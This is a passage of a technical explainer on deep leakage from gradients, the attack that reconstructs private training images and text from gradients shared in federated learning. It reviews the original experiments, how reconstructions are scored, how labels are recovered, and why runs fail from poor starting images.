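# Deep leakage from gradients: how it reconstructs training inputs, why its images show artifacts, and why it fails on trained networks

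## Shared gradients, the attacker, and how a reconstruction is scored

Deep leakage from gradients (DLG) is a method for reconstructing a private training example, such as a photograph, from the gradient of a neural network's loss on that example. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) presented it in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* as a warning about systems in which several parties train one network together and exchange gradients instead of data. DLG returns near-perfect copies of the private images on small, smooth networks with random weights, but it usually fails on trained or realistic networks.

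### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers and outputs one score per class. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to each result. Below, "weights" includes biases except where the difference matters.

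The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. It has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

W_new = W − η · ∇W

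Here W is the weights, ∇W the gradient, and η the learning rate, a small positive number. A step usually uses the average gradient over a batch of examples.

With the weights fixed, the gradient depends only on the example and its label. Different photographs usually give different gradients, so reconstruction attacks try to recover the example and label from the gradient.

### Federated learning

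Ordinary training needs all the data in one place. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, an alternative for data such as the photos and typed text on people's phones. A server sends the current weights to the participants. Each participant computes an update on its own data and sends back only that update. The server then combines the updates into new weights for the next round.

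In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), each participant computes one gradient over all its local data and sends it to the server. The server averages these gradients, counting those from participants with more data more heavily, and takes one training step. In federated averaging (FedAvg), each participant takes many training steps locally and sends back the resulting weights, which the server averages. For example, a participant with 600 examples who uses batches of 10 and goes through the data five times takes 300 steps before sending anything.

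Under FedSGD, an attacking server has the exact gradient at weights it knows. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that under FedAvg, the server can only subtract the weights it sent from the weights it got back. That difference is the accumulated effect of all the local steps, and every step after the first started from weights the server never saw.

McMahan and colleagues thought the scheme had real privacy advantages. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, which is a theorem. They also expected that an update would generally contain much less, but they hedged this by describing summed gradients from a dense image network as a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

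### What the attacker knows

The usual attacker in this literature is an honest-but-curious server. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow the server to store each user's update separately and analyse it. The server may not change the network's architecture to suit the attack or send participants weights that differ from the ones they are really learning. Geiping and colleagues note that without these restrictions the attack becomes nearly trivial.

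The attacker has the architecture, the current weights and one participant's gradient. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions that published attacks make by how easily a real server could satisfy them. Level 0, which is all DLG needs, covers the gradient, the network, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples. Level 1 is general knowledge about images, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Levels 2 to 4 are knowledge of the participant's data distribution, its local training settings, and the batch statistics that some layers compute, all of which Du and colleagues call strong assumptions. Level 5 is tampering with the training.

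The attacker can be the server or, as Zhu and colleagues point out, any participant in a system that has no server and passes gradients directly between neighbours. Either way, the attacker needs to see one participant's gradient by itself. A cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum over many participants prevents this.

Most experiments on DLG also give the attacker an exact FedSGD gradient computed on a single image or a handful. Du and colleagues object that participants in practice send the result of many steps on many batches. Geiping and colleagues use the single image as a proof of concept and as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from larger batches. Because these conditions favor the attacker, a failed reconstruction is more informative than a successful one.

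### How a gradient can contain its input

An attacker can recover the input to one common type of layer with only a division. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* to argue that shared gradients may leak local data to an honest-but-curious server.

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. Write x for the inputs and z for the outputs before the activation function:

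z_i = W_i1 · x_1 + W_i2 · x_2 + … + b_i

Let e_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to z_i, which is often called the output error. The chain rule gives the gradient for each weight and for the bias:

∂loss/∂W_ij = e_i · x_j  and  ∂loss/∂b_i = e_i

The weight gradient is the output error times the input x_j, and the bias gradient is the output error, so dividing the first by the second gives x_j.

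For example, a layer with weights 1 and −0.5, a bias of 0.1 and a single output turns the inputs 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1. If the correct answer is 0.4 and the loss is half the squared difference, the output error is −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5. The participant then sends −0.1 and −0.4 as the weight gradients and −0.5 as the bias gradient. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the inputs, since −0.1 / −0.5 = 0.2 and −0.4 / −0.5 = 0.8. It does not need the correct answer, the loss function or the weights.

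In a real network, the gradient holds many copies of the input. McMahan and colleagues tested a network that classifies handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and its first layer is fully connected with 200 outputs. For a single digit, the gradient of that layer's weights has 200 rows of 784 numbers, and each row is the image multiplied by that row's output error. An attacker can recover the image from any row with a non-zero error. If someone has added noise to the gradient, the attacker can average the copies to reduce it, as Zhu and Blaschko (2020) note in *R-GAP*.

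The division fails on a row whose error is zero, because both gradients are then zero. It also needs a bias. Zhu and Blaschko observe that removing the bias disables this form of the attack, although Geiping and colleagues prove that attackers can still recover the input to a fully connected layer without a bias if they already know the error at its output. With a batch of several examples, the server divides one average by another and gets a blend of the inputs. The division also recovers only the input to the layer it is applied to. In most image classifiers that layer is at the end of the network, so the result is a set of internal features rather than the picture. However, the algebra does not require random weights, and later attacks use the same division against trained networks.

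Image classifiers usually start with convolutional layers rather than a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called the kernel, slides across the image and produces one output at each position. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, the gradient for each weight is a sum over all positions.

For example, suppose a kernel with one weight slides over two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and the output error is −0.5 at both positions. The weight gradient is −0.5 · 0.2 − 0.5 · 0.8 = −0.5 and the bias gradient is −1. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, the mean of the two pixels. Pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 with the same errors would give the same gradients.

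Larger kernels provide more such sums, but rarely enough to determine the input. One face classifier from the earlier privacy literature takes colour images of 62 by 47 pixels, or 8,742 numbers. Its first layer has 32 kernels, each with 3 by 3 weights in each of three colour channels, which gives 864 weight gradients. Even if the attacker knew the output error at every position, there would be about ten unknowns for every equation. Any further information about the image has to come from the gradients of later layers, which depend on the image through non-linear functions, so the attacker cannot extract it with a single division.

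Before 2019, the best-known attacks on such networks recovered only fragments or imitations of the training data. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) identified which words a batch of text contained, because the word-embedding layer has non-zero gradients only for those words. They also trained classifiers to infer properties from an update, such as whether a certain person appeared in the photos. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) had a malicious participant train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, and obtained look-alikes of a class but not the actual training pictures. DLG tries to reconstruct the actual picture by adjusting a made-up input until its gradient matches the observed one.

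### Scoring a reconstruction

Experimenters have the original image, so they can measure how close a reconstruction is to it. The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Lower is better, and identical images score 0. An MSE means little unless the scale of the pixel values is known. Zhu and colleagues, like most later researchers, use values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), while image files commonly use 0 to 255.

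Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same measurement on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), with higher values better. On the 0 to 1 scale,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

The square root of the MSE is a typical pixel error, equal to 10^(−PSNR/20). Each 20 dB increase in PSNR therefore reduces this error by a factor of ten.

| PSNR | MSE | Typical pixel error (0 to 1) | Same error (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
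| 46 dB | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 40 dB | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 13 dB | 0.05 | 0.22 | 57 |

The first and last rows are close to the averages that Geiping and colleagues report for DLG-style attacks on the same small network before and after training. Zhu and Blaschko put the limit of visibility at an MSE of around 0.0001, or 40 dB, so nobody could see the difference at 46 dB. A score of 13 dB indicates little success, because a plain mid-grey rectangle already scores 10.8 dB against an image whose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Mean PSNR can also be misleading, because a few excellent reconstructions can raise the average for a set in which many others failed.

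MSE and PSNR compare images pixel by pixel, which is not how people look at pictures. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 for pixel values from 0 to 255 (a PSNR of about 25 dB), and the results ranged from nearly perfect to plainly degraded. Their score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images in small overlapping windows. For each window, it multiplies three terms that measure how well the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark agree. The usual figure is the mean over all windows. It reaches 1 only for identical images and can fall below 0 where the pattern is reversed. The photograph with uniformly shifted brightness scored 0.99, the one with scattered black and white pixels 0.77 and the blurred one 0.71.

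Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a distance, so lower is better. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images to a network trained to recognise objects and compare its internal features at several layers instead of the pixels. They tuned the weight of each feature on a large collection of human judgments about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. The standard example of why this helps is blur, which changes an image's appearance a great deal but adds rather little squared error. The advantage is moderate. Averaged over their test sets, squared error and SSIM matched human choices about 63% of the time, while off-the-shelf recognition networks matched them 67 to 69% of the time before any tuning. People agreed with one another 74% of the time.

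The scores can disagree about the same reconstruction. An object reconstructed in perfect detail but shifted by a few pixels scores badly on MSE and PSNR, and Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortion either. All four scores also require the original image, which the attacker does not have. The attacker has to judge a finished reconstruction mainly by how closely its gradient matches the one the participant sent.

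## The 2019 experiments: how DLG recovers an input from a gradient

The attacker can compute the gradient of any guess, so Zhu and colleagues start from random noise and a random label and improve both together.

### The algorithm step by step

Let x and y be the private input and its label, F the network, ℓ the training loss and ∇W the observed gradient. A prime marks the attacker's dummy versions. The attacker does the following:

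1. Draw a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ at random, taking each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Run x′ through the network and compute the dummy gradient, ∇W′ = ∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W.
3. Compute the distance D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖². This means subtracting the two gradients entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up over every weight in every layer.
4. Differentiate D with respect to x′ and y′.
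5. Move both a little way in the direction that lowers D: x′ ← x′ − η · ∂D/∂x′ and y′ ← y′ − η · ∂D/∂y′.
6. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, stop and return x′ and y′.

The whole procedure is an attempt to solve

x′\*, y′\* = argmin ‖∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W − ∇W‖²

where the minimum is over all possible dummy inputs and labels. In ordinary training the data stay fixed and the weights move. Here the weights stay fixed and the data move.

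D is a single sum over all weights, so layers with large gradients contribute more to it than layers with small ones. The procedure uses no knowledge of what images look like. About two thirds of the starting pixel values fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1, and no step forces them back.

The fully connected layer from the earlier example is small enough to follow by hand. It has weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, the private inputs are 0.2 and 0.8, the correct answer is 0.4, and the participant sends the gradient (−0.1, −0.4, −0.5). Suppose the attacker starts with 0.5 for both inputs and 0.5 for the answer. The layer's output is then 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, the output error is −0.15, and the dummy gradient is (−0.075, −0.075, −0.15). The distance to the observed gradient is

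D = 0.025² + 0.325² + 0.35² ≈ 0.229

The derivatives of D with respect to the two inputs and the answer are about 1.04, −0.62 and −1.05. One step with η = 0.1 changes the inputs to 0.396 and 0.562 and the answer to 0.605, and D falls to 0.048. Both inputs are now closer to their true values, but the guessed answer is further from its own. In this example D is zero only at the true inputs and the true answer, and further steps lead there. Neither is guaranteed for a deep network, where D = 0 proves only that the gradients match. Whether the images also match has to be tested by experiment.

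### Second derivatives and L-BFGS

The dummy gradient is already a derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. To learn how it would respond to a change in a pixel, the attacker has to differentiate it again, this time with respect to the input:

∂D/∂x′ = 2 · (∂²ℓ/∂W∂x′)ᵀ · (∇W′ − ∇W)

The last factor is the remaining mismatch between the gradients. The middle factor is a table of second derivatives, which converts the mismatch into a change in the pixels. If these second derivatives are zero or erratic, the attacker gets no useful direction even when the mismatch is large.

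Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the network is twice differentiable, which they call a mild assumption that holds for most modern networks. In their image experiments, however, they had to replace ReLU, the usual activation function, with the smooth, S-shaped sigmoid. ReLU's slope jumps at zero and is constant on either side. A reviewer asked for a deeper discussion of this constraint, but the published version does not contain one.

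Zhu and colleagues print step 5 above as plain gradient descent, but in their experiments they used L-BFGS, an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the objective. Plain gradient descent has trouble when an objective curves sharply in one direction and is nearly flat in another, because a step small enough for the sharply curved direction makes little progress in the flat one. This happens even in the three-number example, where D near the solution curves about fifty times more sharply in its most curved direction than in its flattest.

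L-BFGS keeps a record of its recent steps and of how the derivative of D changed over each one. It shortens its steps where the derivative changed a lot over a short distance, which means D curves sharply, and lengthens them where the derivative barely changed. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 100 possible classes, there are 3,172 unknowns. A full table of curvatures would have about ten million entries, while a record of the last 100 steps takes up about 630,000 numbers. L-BFGS needs only the first derivatives of D, but computing them requires second derivatives of the loss because D is itself made up of first derivatives of the loss.

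L-BFGS suits smooth objectives because its record of recent steps is useful only if the curvature at those steps resembles the curvature now. In their reply to reviewers, Geiping and colleagues report that L-BFGS beat their own choice of optimiser on the small untrained network from DLG's public code. They attribute this to the network's smoothness and large final layer, which they describe as ideal for L-BFGS but less realistic.

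L-BFGS can also fail abruptly. Zhu published a notebook with the attack under the account name Lyken17, and one user posted the log of a run beneath it. The distance fell from 117.4 to 0.0004 in 80 iterations, rose to 213.9 by iteration 90, and stayed at exactly that value until the log ended at iteration 290. A reply, apparently from Zhu, blamed L-BFGS and announced tests with a more robust optimiser. By default, the L-BFGS in PyTorch, the library Zhu and colleagues used, does not check that each step lowers the objective, so one bad estimate of the curvature can move the dummy image far outside the normal pixel range. The sigmoid functions are almost flat there, which would explain why the run never recovered. Another user with the same code solved the problem by removing the fixed random seed, so that the attack started from different noise.

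### Guessing the label

A class label is a discrete choice, such as class 37 out of 100, and gradient descent cannot move gradually from one class to the next. Zhu and colleagues replace the label with a list of C unrestricted numbers, one per class, and pass the list through the softmax function:

p_k = exp(y′_k) / (exp(y′_1) + … + exp(y′_C))

The results are positive and add up to 1, so the loss function can treat them as a label divided among the classes. With three classes, the list (2, 0, −1) becomes roughly (0.84, 0.11, 0.04). As the attack lowers D, one entry should approach 1 and the rest 0. The attacker then takes the class with the largest entry as the label.

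DLG can thus start without the label, which the earlier GAN attacks needed. Guessing the label adds unknowns, and the search may settle on the wrong class, but it can also stabilise L-BFGS. For that reason, Geiping and colleagues recommend in their program's comments that the label be guessed even when the attacker knows it. A copy of the program is in the code repository *CPL attack*, which accompanies work by Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020).

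### Several images at once

The number of unknowns grows with the number of images in the batch, while the number of gradient entries stays the same. For example, eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 24,576 pixel values.

Zhu and colleagues found that the basic algorithm converged too slowly on batches, so they changed step 5 to update only one dummy image and its label per iteration. Iteration i updates image i mod N, the remainder of i divided by N, so the attack cycles through the batch. The distance D still compares the gradient of the whole dummy batch with the observed gradient.

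Zhu and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR images with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. The last column of the table shows the number of updates each image received, which is the number of iterations divided by the batch size.

| Batch size | Iterations needed | Updates per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 602 | 301 |
| 4 | 1,173 | 293 |
| 8 | 2,711 | 339 |

Each image needed about the same number of updates whatever the batch size, so the total number of updates grew only slightly faster than the number of images. Images reconstructed from a batch had more artifact pixels than images reconstructed singly, and they came out in a different order from the originals. An attacker cannot recover the original order because the gradient is averaged over the batch, and an average does not depend on order.

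Zhu and colleagues suspect that order also explains why the basic algorithm struggled. A batch of N images has N! possible orderings, or 40,320 for eight images, and they think this makes it hard for the optimiser to choose a direction. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where they presented the paper, objected that all the orderings produce the same loss. The objection is sound in that any ordering would satisfy the attacker, but several dummy images might still move towards the same private image early in the search and interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues give no iteration counts for the basic algorithm on batches, so their experiment cannot separate the ordering explanation from a simpler one they offer elsewhere in the paper, that a larger batch has more variables to solve for. They also do not explain how they combined the one-at-a-time rule with L-BFGS,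 whose record of past steps describes all the variables together.

### The image experiments

For single images, Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. They took images from four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), street photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and faces (LFW). They matched the gradients of all trainable weights using L-BFGS, with a learning rate of 1, a history of 100 steps and the maximum-iterations setting at 20, and ran 1,200 iterations in total.

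A reviewer asked which loop each of the two iteration counts referred to. In PyTorch, a single call to L-BFGS can perform up to 20 updates by default. If the 1,200 iterations are calls, one reconstruction could involve up to 24,000 updates. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper didn't include reconstruction times, and the published version still doesn't.

The final reconstructions that Zhu and colleagues show are nearly identical to the originals, apart from a few stray pixels. The digits on their plain backgrounds were the easiest to recover, and the faces took more iterations. Zhu and colleagues also plotted the gradient distance for individual layers alongside the image error, and the two fell together. This supports the method's premise that, on these networks, an input that produces nearly the right gradient is close to the original.

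*Deep Leakage from Gradients* compares DLG with a GAN-based method from Melis and colleagues, which requires the class label. The GAN method worked well on MNIST. On SVHN it produced a recognisable 9, but not the 9 in the training image. It did worse on the faces and failed on CIFAR. The mean squared error was below 0.03 for DLG on all four datasets and above 0.2 for the GAN method.

These figures are less informative than they look. A useful baseline is a blank picture in the dataset's average colour, whose MSE equals the variance of the pixel values. That variance is about 0.07 for CIFAR-100 and 0.095 for MNIST, calculated from the standard deviations listed in *invert_gradient_attack.py*, a script from the FedSecurity attack software. The GAN method therefore scored worse than a blank picture. Pixel-by-pixel error is also a poor measure of this method, because a GAN is trained to produce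 a convincing member of the class rather than to match each pixel of the private image.

An MSE of 0.03 is also far from a perfect copy, since it corresponds to a PSNR of about 15 dB and a typical pixel error of 0.17, which anyone would notice. Zhu and colleagues report only that the error was below this value, so the true averages may be much lower. It may also be that most runs succeeded almost perfectly and a few bad failures raised the average, since a single run that ends in noise can have an MSE of 1 or more. Zhu and colleagues do not report the spread or the number of failures, and their evidence for pixel-wise accuracy is the pictures in the paper. A year later, Geiping and colleagues provided better numerical support when they measured an average PSNR of about 46 dB on the small untrained network.

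### The text experiment

Zhu and colleagues also attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The training program hides 15% of the words in a sentence, and BERT learns to predict them from the rest. BERT's activation function is already smooth, so they did not have to replace it.

Words, like class labels, are discrete. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a large table. Zhu and colleagues let DLG adjust dummy embeddings instead of words, then replaced each one with the closest entry in the table to find the corresponding word. This replacement removes small errors, because an embedding only has to be closer to the right entry than to any of the roughly 30,000 others. Images have no such step, so every error in a pixel remains in the picture.

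Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on three sentences from the NeurIPS website, allowing 100 iterations. All three began as strings of unrelated words and word fragments. In one, a call for papers, the phrase "annual conference" had appeared by iteration 20, among words such as "novelist" and "dude". By iteration 30 the text read "we invite submissions for the thirty - third annual conference" and continued correctly to the end. The other two sentences were also complete by then, apart from capital letters and the spacing of word fragments.

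Earlier attacks could already list the words in a batch from the gradients of the embedding layer. DLG also recovered their order, and therefore the sentence. But Zhu and colleagues report results for only three short sentences, which they chose themselves, and they do not describe how the attack guessed the hidden words, which serve as the labels in this task. BERT's weights were also random, as in all the paper's experiments. People nearly always start from BERT's published, trained weights, so a participant who adapts BERT to private text would rarely send a gradient like the ones in this test.

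### The claim and the test conditions

Zhu and colleagues write that the DLG attack "can happen anytime during the training". In the next sentence, they say that they used randomly initialised weights in all their experiments, "to be more general".

The claim is true of the procedure, since every step works for any weights and an attacker can therefore run DLG in any round. The experiments do not test whether the result resembles the private image in every round. Random weights are also a special case. A federated system that starts from scratch has them only in the first round, and one that starts from a trained network never has them. One reviewer asked whether the network had been trained to convergence and suggested testing the attack at various stages of training, since training is when an attacker would use it. The published version specifies that the weights are random but adds no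 such test.

Zhu and colleagues also modified ResNet-56, replacing ReLU with sigmoid and removing the strides. The stride is the distance a convolutional layer's kernel moves between outputs. With a stride of 2, the layer computes an output at every second position in each direction and keeps a quarter of the positions. Zhu and colleagues justify both changes by the need for a twice-differentiable network. This explains the sigmoid but not the strides, because a convolution is a weighted sum, and therefore twice differentiable, at any stride. Removing strides does preserve more detail from layer to layer. Geiping and colleagues list it, along with smooth activation functions and untrained weights, among the unrealistic conditions that made the earlier reconstructions easier.

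Even under these conditions, according to Zhu and colleagues, the attack worked only for batches of up to 8 images and resolutions of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A colour image of that size has 12,288 pixel values, while the 224 by 224 images that classifiers commonly take have 150,528. Zhu and colleagues suggest larger batches, higher resolutions, noise and the deletion of small gradient entries as defences.

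### The public code

Zhu and colleagues released a program and a listing, under 20 lines long, of the core of the attack. The listing follows the six steps closely. It draws random data and a random label, passes both to L-BFGS, and computes the dummy gradient in each round, keeping a record of the calculation that PyTorch needs to differentiate the gradient a second time. The listing is a sketch and would not run as printed, because it sets the size of the dummy label by referring to the dummy label itself.

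The network in the public code is much smaller than the ones in the paper. The copy in *CPL attack* has three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer.

| | Paper | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-56 for single images, ResNet-20 for batches, BERT for text | Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer |
| Activation function in the image networks | Sigmoid | Sigmoid |
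| Strides | Removed | 2, 2 and 1 |
| Weights | Random, distribution not stated | Random, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Iterations | 1,200 for images, 100 for text | 300 |
| Documented use | Single images, batches of up to 8, sentences | Single images |

The small network makes the attack easier. With 100 classes it has 85,036 weights, of which 76,900 belong to the fully connected layer. That layer receives 768 numbers computed from the image, and the division described earlier recovers all of them exactly from the gradient. The 8,136 gradient entries of the convolutional layers supply the remaining information about the 3,072 pixel values. A standard ResNet-56 averages its features down to 64 numbers before the last layer, so the division recovers only those 64, and the attack has to get the rest from the gradients of a long chain of non-linear layers.

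The difference matters because later researchers could easily test the small network but had no ready-made code for the main experiments. In the official documentation, the headings for batches and language models have no code beneath them. Under Zhu's notebook, one user asked for the batch code and got no answer. Another reported that DLG still failed on a ResNet after they replaced ReLU with sigmoid and removed the strides, as the paper describes, and a third had the same problem. These anonymous comments are weak evidence, since the users may have made mistakes or drawn their weights from a different distribution, but they suggest that the two changes named in the paper are not enough to reproduce its ResNet results. Another user noticed that the notebook at that time gave the attack the correct label, although the paper describes guessing it. The code listing in the official repository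 does guess the label.

### The reviewers' verdict

All three reviewers found the result interesting, and one was surprised that the gradients alone were enough to recover training data. The most critical reviewer doubted that the attack would work on updates from many steps, an objection Du and colleagues also made later. Systems that exchange the gradient of every step tend to run inside a single computing cluster, where an attacker may be able to read the data directly. The same reviewer asked how the authors had chosen the images they showed, and what reconstructions from randomly sampled gradients would look like.

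The senior reviewer who weighed these reports called the paper by Zhu and colleagues "a borderline case" and noted that the attack might not be plausible for batched gradients. The argument for accepting it was that large companies were adopting federated learning, in some cases assuming it protected privacy, and evidence to the contrary could change their decisions.

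## Wrong labels and wrong starting images: runs that end at a false solution

Gradient matching can fail even on the small untrained network where DLG works best. The optimiser may settle on the wrong class or get stuck at an image whose gradient does not match the observed one. The attacker can find the right class with a simple calculation, and restarting from a different image often works when a run gets stuck. Neither fix helps when two different images have the same gradient.

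### How often DLG guesses the wrong label

In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) counted how often DLG recovered the wrong label. They ran 1,000 attacks on LeNet, a small convolutional network like the one in DLG's public code, using new random weights and up to 300 L-BFGS iterations each time. They compared the label that DLG guessed along with the image against one they read directly from the gradient.

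| Dataset | Classes | Correct labels, DLG | Correct labels, read from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 89.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.3% | 100% |
| LFW | 5,749 | 79.1% | 100% |

Between a tenth and a fifth of the DLG runs ended on the wrong class. This is still far better than random guessing, which would be right 1% of the time on CIFAR-100.

On this network, a wrong label can't produce an exact match to the observed gradient. The last layer is fully connected and has a bias, so the division described earlier applies to it. If the dummy gradient matched the observed one exactly, the division would give the same internal features for the dummy and private images. The same features produce the same class scores, and the same scores with the same output errors imply the same label. A run that ends on the wrong label therefore leaves the distance D above zero, which the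 attacker can see.

### Reading the label from the last layer

The label can be read off because of the form of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Let z_k be the network's score for class k, p_k the probability that the softmax function computes from the scores, and c the correct class. The loss is

ℓ = −log p_c = −z_c + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Its derivative with respect to each score is the output error of the last layer:

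e_k = p_k − 1 if k = c, and e_k = p_k otherwise

Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the error is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. In the earlier softmax example, the three probabilities were 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the correct class is the second, the errors are 0.84, −0.89 and 0.04.

The last layer's bias gradients equal these errors, so the attacker only has to find the negative one. Zhao and colleagues use the weight gradients instead, which also works when the layer has no bias. The weight gradients for class k form the row e_k · a, where a is the list of features entering the last layer. ReLU and sigmoid never produce negative features, so if the features come from either one, only the correct class's row has negative entries.

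Other activation functions can produce features of both signs. The attacker then takes the dot product of each pair of rows. For rows j and k this equals e_j · e_k · ‖a‖², which is negative only if one of the two rows belongs to the correct class. With three or more classes, the label is the one whose row has a negative dot product with every other row. With two classes, this comparison cannot identify the label because each row is the negative of the other.

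None of this depends on the weights, so the rule holds at any stage of training and for any layers before the last one. Training makes the errors smaller but doesn't change their signs. When a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the error for that class is −0.001 and the other errors add up to 0.001. The rule fails only if the probability is so close to 1 that rounding turns the negative error into zero.

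Zhao and colleagues used this rule in an attack called iDLG, which first finds the label, then keeps it fixed and adjusts only the dummy image. On all three datasets, a larger share of reconstructions fell below every error threshold they tried with iDLG than with DLG. The gap was widest on the faces. For one LFW face, iDLG took 90 iterations to reach about the quality that DLG reached after 200, but Zhao and colleagues don't report an average speed-up.

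The rule requires the gradient of a single example, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In a batch, the averaged error for a class is its average predicted probability minus its share of the batch. Suppose a batch has one image of class A and one of class B, and the average probabilities for classes A, B and C are 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20. The averaged errors are −0.35, 0.15 and 0.20, so the error for class B is positive even though class B is in the batch.

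*Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) proves that an attacker who knew the network's outputs for the batch could still work out how often each label occurs. The server does not see those outputs, but several later methods recover batch labels anyway. According to *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), the earlier ones assume that no class occurs twice, need non-negative activation functions, or work well only on untrained networks. Its own method did better than them on both untrained and well-trained networks.

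### The starting image

DLG can find the right label and still fail to reconstruct the image. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that on MNIST, DLG found the label in 95.1% of attacks but the image in only 68.6%, so at least a quarter of the attacks failed despite having the right label.

Wei and colleagues then compared random noise, the most common starting image (*A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, 2022), with four alternatives: a small tile of noise repeated across the image, a plain dark or light image, a plain red, green or blue image, and a real image from the training data. They attacked 100 images per dataset with ten random seeds, using L-BFGS for up to 300 iterations and reading the label from the gradient. The network was a LeNet for the faces and ResNet-20 for the CIFAR images. The table gives a selection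 of their results, with the average number of iterations in successful attacks and the success rate.

| Starting image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91, 87% | 125, 100% | 71, 86% |
| Noise tile, repeated 4 by 4 | 25, 98% | 57, 99.5% | 19, 99.7% |
| Plain dark | 34, 99% | 58, 100% | 34, 100% |
| Plain green | 78, 96% | 61, 88% | 28, 100% |
| Real training image | 23, 100% | 35, 100% | 13, 100% |

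Repeating a tile of noise cut the number of iterations by more than half on all three datasets. It is less clear that the alternative starting images make attacks more reliable. Wei and colleagues write that the alternatives always beat random noise, but on CIFAR-100 random noise succeeded every time and the green image failed in 12% of attacks. Elsewhere, the same paper reports success rates for random noise of 75% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100, also with a limit of 300 iterations, and does not explain the difference.

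Some of the failures were slow runs. With a limit of 100 iterations, attacks starting from noise succeeded 36% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100, compared with the 75% and 85% just mentioned for 300 iterations. The successful runs on CIFAR-10 took 67 to 272 iterations, so the limit of 300 probably cut off others that would have succeeded.

Wei and colleagues call a real training image the theoretically optimal start. They describe it in one place as an image of the same class as the private one and in another as a random item from the training set, so it is unclear whether the class matters or any real photograph would do. Either way, this start requires knowledge of the participants' data that DLG does not otherwise need.

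To explain why the start matters, Wei and colleagues cite a theorem that after T steps of gradient descent, the objective is within 2L · ‖x₀ − x\*‖² / T of its minimum, where x₀ is the starting image, x\* the solution and L a measure of how sharply the objective curves. A start closer to the solution therefore gives a better guarantee. But the theorem applies only to convex objectives, which are shaped like a single bowl. They argue that D is generally convex because the dummy image acts like a layer with no activation function. That argument is mistaken, because D depends on the dummy image through the whole network. A convex objective also has no false minima, so the theorem cannot explain runs that get stuck in one.

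Wang, Deng and colleagues (2020) also compared starting images in *SAPAG*, using a variant of DLG that measures the distance between gradients differently. For some private images, starting from random noise was faster and gave a better reconstruction than starting from an image of one constant value. For others, the constant image worked better. They attribute this to the pattern of each private image but do not report how often each start did better. An attacker cannot see that pattern in advance, so it is practical to try several starts.

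An attacker can also compute a starting image. Zhu and Blaschko first ran R-GAP, their attack that solves equations layer by layer, working backwards through the network, and used its result as DLG's starting image. On LeNet, DLG then needed only 8% of its usual iterations to produce a copy with no visible errors. When they replaced the sigmoid with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU, R-GAP's result was almost perfect, with an MSE of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but DLG's optimiser moved away from it and raised the error to about 0.0005.

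### Twin data: different images with the same gradient

The failures described so far were runs that did not match the gradient. Zhu and Blaschko discovered that a run can match it exactly and still return the wrong image. They call an input "twin data" if it differs from the private one but produces the same gradient.

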